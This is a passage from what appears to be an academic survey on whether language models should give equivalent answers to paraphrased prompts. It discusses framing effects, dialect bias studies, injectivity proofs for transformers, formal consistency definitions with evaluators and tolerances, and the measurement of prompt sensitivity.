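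Models can also make too little use of wording. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models passages in African American English or standard American English, then compared the probabilities they assigned to continuations in each dialect. All six assigned higher probability to the standard continuations, even after passages in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation after African American English 59.9% of the time, although Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. Part of this could be legitimate, because informal spelling varies and a good predictor has to spread its probability over more spellings. Scarcity probably matters too, since African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Still,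 after a paragraph in one dialect, a predictor should assign higher probability to a continuation in the same dialect. These models seem to be ignoring evidence in the wording, and a test that rewarded equal outputs would reward them for it.

### Frames that leak information

Decision theorists have had a similar dispute about people since the 1980s. In a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, but most people choose certainty when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions must lead to identical decisions.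 In 1986 they called this principle, known as description invariance, an "essential condition for a theory of choice that claims normative status".

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that this principle leaves the word "equivalent" too vague. Two descriptions, or frames, can be logically equivalent while a speaker's choice between them still tells the listener something. Sher and McKenzie propose a stricter standard, information equivalence, which holds only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. The argument is a short piece of Bayesian reasoning. Let $C$ be some background fact, and suppose that speakers choosing between frames "A" and "B" are more likely to say "A" when $C$ is true:

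$$P(\text{“A”} \mid C) > P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid \text{“A”}) > P(C \mid \text{“B”})$$

Their stock example is minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all beef is leaner than usual. Sellers write "lean" on 80% of the leaner beef and 40% of the rest, and write "fat" otherwise. A shopper who reads "75% lean" should then assign a probability of 0.67 to the beef being leaner than usual, and one who reads "25% fat" should assign 0.25, so it is rational for them to rate the beef differently.

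In a later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie report strong evidence that speakers do leak relevant information in this way when they describe a single proportion. They consider the case for leakage less clear in choices between risky options, like the disease problem. Psychologists haven't settled the matter, and Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) still contrast the view that "lean" just has nicer associations with the view that listeners draw a sensible inference. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether the leaked information might be part of what the sentences mean. If so, "75% lean" and "25% fat" wouldn't be exact paraphrases.

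If wording affects a language model's choices because it leaks information the problem leaves out, the effect should shrink once the model can look things up. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble and let them first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards. They mostly opened the cards about the worst case and about reliability. The gap between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" versions shrank in most models, but in a balanced comparison it fell below 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the choice in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points, and it is hard to see what leaked information could justify gaps that large. However, the models in this experiment all answer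 directly, and Ge and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering are largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

### Where substitution fails

Sher and McKenzie argue that logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. Participants in an experiment learn that a speaker said "A", because the experimenter can't give them the knowledge that A directly. The fact that a speaker said "A" isn't equivalent to the fact that a speaker said "B", even if A and B are logically equivalent. This is their answer to the objection that it shouldn't matter which of the two someone learns, since everything that follows from A also follows from B. A language model is always in the same position as the participants, because it only receives what somebody typed.

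Wording should clearly change the output when a prompt is about words. "How many letters are there in 'doctor'?" and "How many letters are there in 'physician'?" have different answers even though the quoted words are near synonyms. Similarly, if a prompt asks why "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" is funny, replacing "lost interest" with "got bored" removes the pun that the answer would explain.

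Equivalence also fails in reports of belief, though less obviously. Suppose Mary has read *Huckleberry Finn* and believes that Mark Twain wrote it, but has never heard the name Samuel Clemens. Most people would say she doesn't believe that Samuel Clemens wrote it, although the names refer to the same man. Some philosophers insist that her belief is about the man under either name, so strictly she does believe that Clemens wrote it. But a model that gave this answer without explanation would mislead most people who asked.

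A defender of consistency can reply that these pairs express different intents, so Definition 2.1 doesn't require them to match. That is correct, but it means that swapping words or names for others with the same meaning or reference isn't enough to produce equivalent prompts. A model also can't discard the wording once it has worked out the intent. After asking about the capital of France, a user might ask "Was my question grammatical?" or "Translate what I just asked into Spanish". A network whose hidden states became identical for all paraphrases couldn't answer. At most, one can ask that the wording not affect the answer to the current question.

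### Predicting text, choosing a response and estimating a probability

Whether wording should matter depends on what the model's probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, separate three targets that researchers often treat as one. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that predicts text should output "heads" as often as people write it in texts like the prompt, which might be 80% of the time if writers favour the word. A model scored on the accuracy of its guesses should output "heads" every time. A model prompted for the probability of heads should output 60%.

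Here is how the targets apply to the coin and to the question about paracetamol, with the same invented numbers as before.

| Target | Coin: probability for heads | Clinical phrasing | Everyday phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the text | 0.8 | mg/kg follows: 0.58 | mg/kg follows: 0.22 |
| Choose the best guess | 1 | guess "mg/kg": 1 | guess "mg/kg": 0 |
| Estimate the event | 0.6 | a given dose is safe: $p$ | a given dose is safe: $p$ |

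For predicting text, the mixture argument is simply right, and invariance is a mistake unless the phrasing is uninformative.

When a model must choose a single response, the effect of wording is less stable than either side tends to assume. The best guess changes when the probability crosses one half, so the modest difference between 0.58 and 0.22 in the table produces opposite guesses. If the correct predictions had been 0.58 and 0.52, the guesses would have been the same. A model can therefore switch its answer completely on slight evidence, or ignore the wording entirely, and be choosing optimally in both cases.

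Invariance is most appropriate for estimating the probability of an event. The safety of a dose for a particular child doesn't depend on who asks. There are exceptions, because the wording of a question can be evidence about its answer. A neighbour who asks "Is the museum still closed?" has given some evidence that it was closed recently. For a settled public fact like the capital of France, such evidence is negligible compared with everything else a model has read.

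Some prompts that look equivalent call for different distributions. One prompt might be the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", and another might quote that fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy, who used such a pair in 2023, wrote that a perfect model would give the same probabilities for both. Wagner and Abend disagree, arguing that after the bare fragment, "are" should get a probability close to how often it follows that fragment in text. When the prompt asks for the most likely word, "are" should get a probability close to 1 if it is the most frequent continuation. On their account, the gap that Hu and Levy measured isn't a defect in the model.

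Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it rather than read it off the token probabilities. It would then be natural to require that equivalent prompts get the same stated probability. They concede that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% don't happen 70% of the time. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret in a real assistant. Developers who train a model to earn high scores for its responses usually penalize it for straying too far from the original text predictor, so a probability of 0.7 on "Paris" may reflect both how likely the word is in text and how well the response would score.

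### Serving a request

An obvious reply to the mixture argument is that an assistant isn't there to continue a document. Andreas accepts much of this, noting that many applications, including question answering, need a model of one specific agent rather than a whole population. Wagner and Abend make a similar point using a population in which 10% of people think the Earth is flat. A model that mirrored this population would confidently answer that the Earth is flat in a tenth of its conversations. It would be better to answer every time that the Earth is round and that a minority believes otherwise.

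In ordinary text, the person who asks about a dose often goes on writing, so the style of the question helps predict what comes next. In a conversation with an assistant, somebody else writes the answer, and it should be as accurate for a careless writer as for a careful one. This removes one large source of variation. But the answer should also suit the person who asked. A clinician may want the dose in mg/kg and a parent may want it in spoonfuls, so some sensitivity to phrasing remains useful.

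*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) builds this distinction into a system. The system removes demographic cues that don't affect the answer from a query, generates the content from the neutral version, and can then adapt the style to the user. Current models don't separate content from style as cleanly. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that markers of identity in users' writing changed the substance of answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. Their answers to factual questions were also more likely to lean conservative for older people and liberal for younger people. These changes go well beyond adapting an answer to its reader, because the facts don't depend on the reader's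 age.

### Cues that a model should ignore

A further reply is that some cues should be off limits even if they predict well. The best-known test is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which examined 12 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now several generations old. The researchers adapted a linguistics experiment in which listeners judge speakers by their voices. They put tweets in African American English or standard American English into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to various adjectives. Some of the tweets formed pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and another beginning "I am so happy".

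The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", also among the most common stereotypes in American surveys from 1933 and 1951. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. These rates combine the paired tweets with unpaired ones, so differences in content may explain some of the gap, although Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more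 of this hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback improved what models openly said about African Americans but had no clear effect on the hidden associations.

Whether the argument from prediction works here depends on what is being predicted. Hofmann and colleagues trace the associations to the training texts, which include parodies of African American English written to ridicule its speakers. The associations may therefore be fairly accurate as a prediction of what people write on the internet, but they are worthless as an estimate of whether someone committed a crime. Even if dialect did correlate with guilt, a court would have to disregard it. The paired prompts aren't strictly equivalent, because each quotes a different sentence and so describes a different speaker. The case for equal outputs rests on fairness, not on any connection between consistency and world models.

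Later experiments have mostly confirmed that dialect affects models' judgements, though the size of the effect varies between them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate the paired tweets on 12 traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet alone, and they grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Labelling the dialect generally didn't reduce the bias and often made it worse. Kondapally and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding on open mentions of race, though naming a dialect isn't quite the same as naming a race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large effects, in the same direction under three wordings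 of the prompt.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, give more reason for caution about the size of the effect. They had ten open models judge speakers as tenants, neighbours or roommates, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English. Negative adjectives were more probable after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American English, but the average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of a trivial change such as describing the person as someone who likes red or blue. Opposites also rose together, as when Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate. The tests are probably detecting, in part, that probabilities tend to move whenever any text changes. Stereotypes still explain part of the effect, because the adjectives differ by dialect in recognisable ways. "Foreign"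 rose most for Nigerian Pidgin, and "shady" for African American English.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to train the cue away by teaching Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, and had mixed effects when it compared them side by side. Turning a text predictor into an assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score an assistant's responses during training. These models often scored texts in African American English lower than their standard counterparts, and their judgments of the African American English texts matched human preferences less often. Training on such scores rewards an assistant for continuing to use the cue.

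### Style as a confounded signal

Kunievsky and Evans also have a reply that doesn't depend on fairness. They see accidental correlations in human text, which make phrasing a "confounded signal" of what users want. In the paracetamol example, suppose a tester collects questions from equal numbers of clinicians and lay people and rewrites each in one of the two phrasings, chosen by a coin toss. The phrasing is then unrelated to who wrote the question. The correct probability that the writer would continue in mg/kg is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40 for both phrasings, the same prediction that looked like a mistake earlier. A model that still predicts 0.58 and 0.22 has an extra loss of about 0.07 nats per prediction, the same as the invariant predictor had on natural text.

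So each side is right about a different population of prompts. Training rewards a model for its predictions about people who chose their own words. A paraphrase test, in which a program does the rewording, measures something closer to the effect of changing the words while holding the person fixed. Similar prompts also occur outside the laboratory. A doctor might dictate a question in everyday language, and a parent might have a program polish an email before sending it. As more people write with such help, the links between style and writer will weaken, and a model that relies on them will make more mistakes. That is a good practical reason to want consistency, but it doesn't show that a model which learned those links failed to understand the question, because the links were real in the texts it learned from.

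A tester can avoid much of the disagreement by stating the relevant fact in the prompt. If both versions begin with "I'm a paediatric nurse", the wording gives little further evidence about the writer, and in the invented example the correct prediction is 0.7 for both. If a model's predictions still differ, an inference about who is asking can't justify the difference.

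## The middle view: only the content of the answers should match

Stating who is asking removes one good reason for a model's predictions to depend on wording, but even then, a language model will almost always give slightly different probabilities for two perfect paraphrases, if only in a late decimal place. Better training can't remove this difference. This is the main reason for the middle view, which requires only that equivalent prompts produce answers with the same content in nearly the same proportions.

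### Why different prompts give different states

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which the hidden state at each position combines information from the positions before it. The state at the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states:

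$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are prompts, $r$ is the last-token state, and $\theta_T$ is the network's parameters after $T$ steps of training. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components without kinks or jumps. It also assumes that the initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, and that training takes finitely many gradient descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the loss) with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the draw of initial parameters.

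In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and let $\delta(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their states, as a function of the parameters. Every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, so $\delta$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. So it is enough to find one parameter setting at which the two states differ, and they construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, they set up the network so that the last state records that token and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make the last position draw almost all its information from the first token that differs.

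A random initialization then has zero probability of making the two states coincide. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the probability that even one pair coincides is also zero. Training preserves this result because, apart from negligible exceptions, a gradient step can't reduce a region of parameter space to a set with zero volume.

The proof doesn't account for the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* and acknowledges this gap. On a computer, the parameters lie on a finite grid, so an argument about sets with no volume doesn't strictly apply. The guarantee for training also doesn't cover some common practices, such as clipping large gradients and updating parameters in low precision. For actual models, experiments are therefore better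 evidence than the theorem.

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each one with every vocabulary token in turn. For Gemma 3, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and they again found no collisions. Randomly sampled texts are rarely paraphrases of each other, so these tests don't measure how close the states of paraphrases typically are.

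Someone can build collisions into a model, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the network's input). Rounding can also cause them. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored a model's weights in 4 bits, but von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves and found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits and none at 8 bits.

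Long, repetitive prompts are a further exception. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that, under an assumption about how the network encodes position, the states for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which puts no lower limit on the distance. When Gemma 7B was asked how many ones were in a string of ones, adding another one to a string of only about 50 changed the state by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. In a similar copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. These near-collisions don't support the case for exact equality, because the two counting prompts have different correct answers and the model should be more sensitive to the difference between them.

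### From states to probabilities

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues is about hidden states. Extending it to output distributions is an inference that needs one more condition. Let $h$ be the final state and $w_i$ the vector that the model uses to score token $i$. The score, or logit, is the product $w_i \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

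Dividing by the probability of some reference token, numbered 0, cancels the sum and leaves

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_0} = (w_i - w_0)\cdot h$$

If another state $h'$ gives the same probabilities, then $(w_i - w_0)\cdot(h - h') = 0$ for every token $i$, so going from one state to the other changes all the logits by the same amount. This could happen if, for instance, every token's vector had the same first coordinate. Changing the first coordinate of $h$ would then add the same number to every logit, and softmax would cancel it.

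If the differences $w_i - w_0$ span the whole space of hidden states, different states must give different probabilities. *All or None* (2024) and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) include this spanning requirement in their diversity condition. It can hold only if there are more tokens than dimensions in the hidden state, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) notes.

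Large models easily have enough tokens. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-3.5 Turbo has 100,277 tokens and roughly 4,600 dimensions. They also show that the output probabilities of a suitable set of tokens determine the final state up to a linear transformation, unless the vectors for those tokens are linearly dependent. In practice, the vectors for some tokens at the start of the vocabulary were nearly dependent. They avoided this by choosing tokens at random and taking 100 more than the minimum.

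If the spanning condition holds, two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the first token of the reply. Their full output distributions then differ too, because the probability of a first token is the total probability of all replies that begin with it. Like the result for hidden states, this result assumes exact arithmetic. On a real machine, rounding can make two nearly equal distributions identical, or make the same prompt give different distributions on different runs.

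In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the latter by repeatedly running the same prompts through four open models alongside changing sets of other prompts. Servers commonly process prompts in batches like this. The other prompts in a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which affects the result because of rounding. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 and 1 varied much less.

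Under a literal reading of Definition 2.1, an ordinary transformer fails consistency for almost every pair of paraphrases and passes sensitivity for almost every pair of different requests, regardless of what it has learned about users.

### Comparing what the responses say

Kunievsky and Evans concede that their first definition may ask too much. If a model answers "How much is 1+2?" with "three" more often under one phrasing and "3" more often under another, they would still call it consistent. Their relaxed version, Definition 2.4, brings in an evaluator made up of two functions. One, $\tilde\tau$, assigns each prompt an intent. The other, $V$, assigns each response a value, which might be a number, a category or a vector that represents its meaning. Adding up the probabilities of the responses that share a value gives a distribution over values, $\pi_V(\cdot \mid p)$. A model has "sufficient"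 intent comprehension if these two conditions hold for every pair of prompts:

$$\text{if } \tilde\tau(p_i) = \tilde\tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

$$\text{if } \tilde\tau(p_i) \neq \tilde\tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

If $V$ records only the number in a reply, "three" and "3" have the same value, and if it records only the city, so do "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The argument for this view is that a model understands a user well enough if the user can't tell apart its responses to two prompts with the same intent.

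This version fits the arguments on both sides better than exact equality does. The argument from belief supports equal confidence in answers but implies nothing about exact strings. The argument that wording is evidence is most convincing for style, since a reply can reasonably suit its reader. However, content and style can be hard to separate. In the paracetamol example, suppose the child weighs 16 kg and the syrup contains 120 mg per 5 ml spoonful. "15 mg/kg" and "two spoonfuls" are then the same dose, but an evaluator can recognise this only if it has the child's weight and the syrup's strength.

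As defined, $V$ takes only the response as input, which is a problem for yes-or-no questions. "Yes" in reply to "Is the pharmacy open?" and "no" in reply to "Is the pharmacy closed?" convey the same fact. With an evaluator that records only "yes" or "no", a perfectly reliable model would appear as inconsistent as possible on this pair. A tester can either assign the two questions different intents or give the evaluator both the prompt and the response, as Kuhn and colleagues do.

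### Earlier ways of pooling wordings

Researchers had reasons to add up the probabilities of synonymous replies before anyone applied the idea to paraphrased prompts. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied multiple-choice tests in which the model's answer is the option with the highest probability. Strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed total probability, so a correct option can lose because the model also gives probability to synonyms that aren't on the list.

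Suppose, with invented numbers, that the options are "computer" and "typewriter", and that two phrasings of a question give these probabilities:

| String | First phrasing | Second phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| "computer" | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "PC" (not an option) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| "typewriter" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model gives the concept of a computer a probability of 0.55 for both phrasings, but the tester records "typewriter" for the first and "computer" for the second, as if rewording the question had reversed the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of each option's synonyms, which is 0.25 for the first phrasing if "typewriter" has none. It also gives a way to check whether competition could have changed the answer. If the total probability of the strings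 that aren't options is less than the gap between the top two options, it couldn't have. Here that total is 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so the check doesn't rule out competition.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed adjusting each option's score for how likely it already is in that kind of task, before the model sees the particular question. This helps options that are rare words, but it doesn't add up synonyms. Adding them up requires a way to decide which strings belong together. For free-form answers, Kuhn and colleagues supplied one with their test of whether two replies imply each other. Semantic entropy, their measure of a model's uncertainty, is the entropy of the resulting groups:

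$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

The grouping step of semantic entropy is useful for testing consistency. A tester can sample replies to both prompts, group them all together by meaning, and compare how often each group occurs under each prompt. The entropy itself is a poor test, because a model that answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% under one phrasing, and the reverse under another, has the same semantic entropy for both.

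### Closeness within a tolerance

Definition 2.4 still requires exact equality, but between the probabilities of values. Pooling responses doesn't make this much easier to satisfy, because the probability of a value is a sum of string probabilities, which vary smoothly with the network's parameters. Two prompts would therefore give equal probabilities only by coincidence, unless the evaluator ignores every difference between them. A real model might give Paris a probability of 0.9997 under one phrasing and 0.9996 under another, and it would fail to meet the definition.

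Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a tolerance in Definition 2.6. The evaluator chooses a distance $d$ between distributions, such as total variation, and a number $\varepsilon \geq 0$. The conditions become

$$\text{if } \tilde\tau(p_i) = \tilde\tau(p_j), \text{ then } d\bigl(\pi_V(\cdot \mid p_i), \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_j)\bigr) \leq \varepsilon$$

$$\text{if } \tilde\tau(p_i) \neq \tilde\tau(p_j), \text{ then } d\bigl(\pi_V(\cdot \mid p_i), \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_j)\bigr) > \varepsilon$$

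and setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives back Definition 2.4. The tolerance allows for harmless changes of vocabulary, the randomness of sampling and mistakes by the evaluator. The results of Fu and colleagues also suggest a minimum for it. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, a model can fail the test by differing from itself.

A tolerance on probabilities doesn't guarantee that two prompts get the same reply. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 under one phrasing and 0.48 under another, it passes with a tolerance of 0.10, but an application that always shows the most likely answer will show "yes" for the first phrasing and "no" for the second.

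Close output distributions are also weaker evidence about a network's internal representations than equal ones. If two models of the same size satisfy the diversity condition and give exactly the same output distribution for every input, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are close in KL divergence but whose representations are related non-linearly.

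### Measuring closeness without an evaluator

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index of closeness that needs no judgment about which responses are synonymous. It is based on the idea that if a model isn't sensitive to wording, a response to one prompt should be about equally likely under a reworded one. Take $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the same intent, and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is the average, over all ordered pairs of different prompts, of the change in log-likelihood per token:

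$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}$$

POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over many such sets. A score of zero means swapping prompts never changes the likelihood of these responses, and higher scores mean more sensitivity.

The index has the advantage of detecting changes in confidence that the replies don't show. If a model answers "3" under both of two phrasings, with probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other, the replies are identical but $\psi$ is 0.41. Chatterjee and colleagues intended this, since they count a model as sensitive if its confidence varies. The index also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can get a good score.

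However, POSIX depends on the exact wording of replies. Suppose a model says "three" with probability 0.8 and "3" with probability 0.2 under one phrasing, and the reverse under another. If each phrasing yields its likelier reply, and each reply is one token long, $\psi$ is log 4, or about 1.39, even though the answer never changes. Chatterjee and colleagues expect replies with similar meanings to have similar likelihoods in most cases, but acknowledge exceptions, even when the replies are the same string.

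Dividing by length causes the opposite error. It makes short and long replies comparable, but it also dilutes a change in a single important word. For example, a model might give 50-token replies that open with "Yes" or "No", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the first phrasing and 0.1 and 0.9 under the second. If the rest of each reply is equally likely under both phrasings once the first word is fixed, $\psi$ is log 9 divided by 50, or 0.044. That is lower than any average in the paper's main results, even though the model's most likely answer has reversed.

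Those results cover eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt template had by far the largest effect. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the index was 1.11 for template changes and 0.11 for paraphrases. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had a larger effect than template changes, with an index of 0.25 compared with 0.15. Part of the effect on multiple-choice questions may come from how the answer is written, since a new template can make "(B)" more likely than "B" without changing which option the model picks.

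The eight models are four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each tuned version was more sensitive than its base model to paraphrases of open-ended requests. For Llama 2, for example, the index rose from 0.25 to 0.66. Tuning may make models more dependent on phrasing. The increase could also be a side effect of tuned models putting more of their probability on a few replies, which makes likelihood ratios more extreme, as lowering the temperature would. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator that compares answers would help, but we would again face the problem of choosing an evaluator.

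### What the choice of evaluator decides

An evaluator can make any model pass the relaxed test by choosing how to label responses and prompts. If every response is assigned the same value, all prompts have the same distribution over values, so consistency holds automatically. The model then fails the sensitivity condition if there are at least two intents, but the evaluator also assigns the intents and can avoid this by giving every prompt the same one. Alternatively, the evaluator can give every prompt its own intent and count only identical strings as the same response. Consistency then holds trivially because no two prompts share an intent, and an ordinary transformer passes sensitivity because it gives almost every prompt a different distribution.

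| Prompts with the same intent | Responses with the same value | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | All responses | Passes | Nothing to test |
| No two prompts | Identical strings only | Nothing to test | Passes |
| Paraphrases | Identical strings only | Fails | Passes |
| Paraphrases | All responses | Passes | Fails |

None of these four results depends on what the model has learned. A test is informative only when the evaluator falls between the extremes, so a claim that a model is consistent means little without a description of the evaluator used. The tester should also choose the evaluator before seeing the outputs, because afterward they could easily find one that hides the differences.

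Even a sensible evaluator ignores some differences between answers. One that records only the dose would treat "240 mg" and "240 mg, but see a doctor today" as the same answer. If a model adds the warning for one style of writing and omits it for another, it passes the test while giving some parents worse advice. An evaluator of content would also miss it if a model gave everyone the right facts but condescended to people who write in a particular dialect. What counts as content depends on what users need, and the definition leaves that judgment to the evaluator.

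Coarse values also make the sensitivity condition too strict. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" are different requests with the same answer. An ideal model gives Paris a probability of essentially 1 for both, so it fails the condition when $V$ records the city. It is reasonable to require different distributions over answers only when the requests ought to have different answers.

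### Closeness doesn't form classes

Exact equality sorts prompts into separate groups, because if the first prompt's distribution matches the second's and the second's matches the third's, the first and third also match. This can fail if the distributions only have to be close. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 for three prompts, and the tolerance is 0.10. For yes-or-no answers, total variation is the difference between these probabilities. The second prompt is 0.08 from each of the others, which is within the tolerance, but the first and third are 0.16 apart.

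Inferring intents from the model's outputs now leads to a contradiction. The first two prompts should share an intent, and so should the last two, which means all three should, but the first and third are too far apart. In fact, no assignment of intents lets this model satisfy Definition 2.6, which requires two prompts to have the same intent exactly when their distributions are within the tolerance. This is because two distributions can both be within 0.10 of a third without being within 0.10 of each other.

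This can penalise a model for forecasting well. Suppose the three prompts ask whether it will rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 50%, 58% and 66% are excellent forecasts. The questions have different intents, so the sensitivity condition requires the answers for Monday and Tuesday to differ by more than 0.10. These forecasts differ by only 0.08, so the model would have to make at least one of them worse to pass.

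If the three prompts are instead paraphrases of one question, the failure is real, but a careless test can miss it. A tester who rewords a prompt repeatedly and compares each version only with the previous one may find every difference within the tolerance, but ten steps of 0.10 can move the probability of "yes" from 0 to 1. It is safer to compare every pair, or to require each phrasing to be within half the tolerance of one reference distribution, which guarantees that any two phrasings are within the full tolerance of each other.

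The rain example needs a different remedy because the problem there is using the same cut-off for paraphrases and for different requests. A tester can keep the tolerance for paraphrases and, for different requests, require only that the model's answers differ by about as much as the correct answers do. If the correct answers aren't known, the tester can instead drop the cut-off and compare the variation in answers between phrasings of one request with the variation between requests.

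## How much the answers of current models change with wording

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of factual queries, each phrased in several ways. Models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word, often gave contradictory answers to different phrasings of the same query. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which measures how much a model's accuracy changes when only the format of a prompt changes, such as its capitalization or the spacing between its fields. The largest difference Sclar and colleagues found was 76 percentage points, a result that Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still cite in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

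A worst case over many formats doesn't show how much a typical rewording matters. Three other things can make a model look more sensitive than it is. Sampled replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, a rigid scorer can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, and a careless paraphrase can change the request. Most researchers count how often rewording turns a right answer wrong, and those counts depend heavily on how they handle these three problems.

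### Scoring errors

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions and the way they asked for an answer, but not the questions. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the older method, scoring by the probability the model gives each option, with a newer one in which another language model judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

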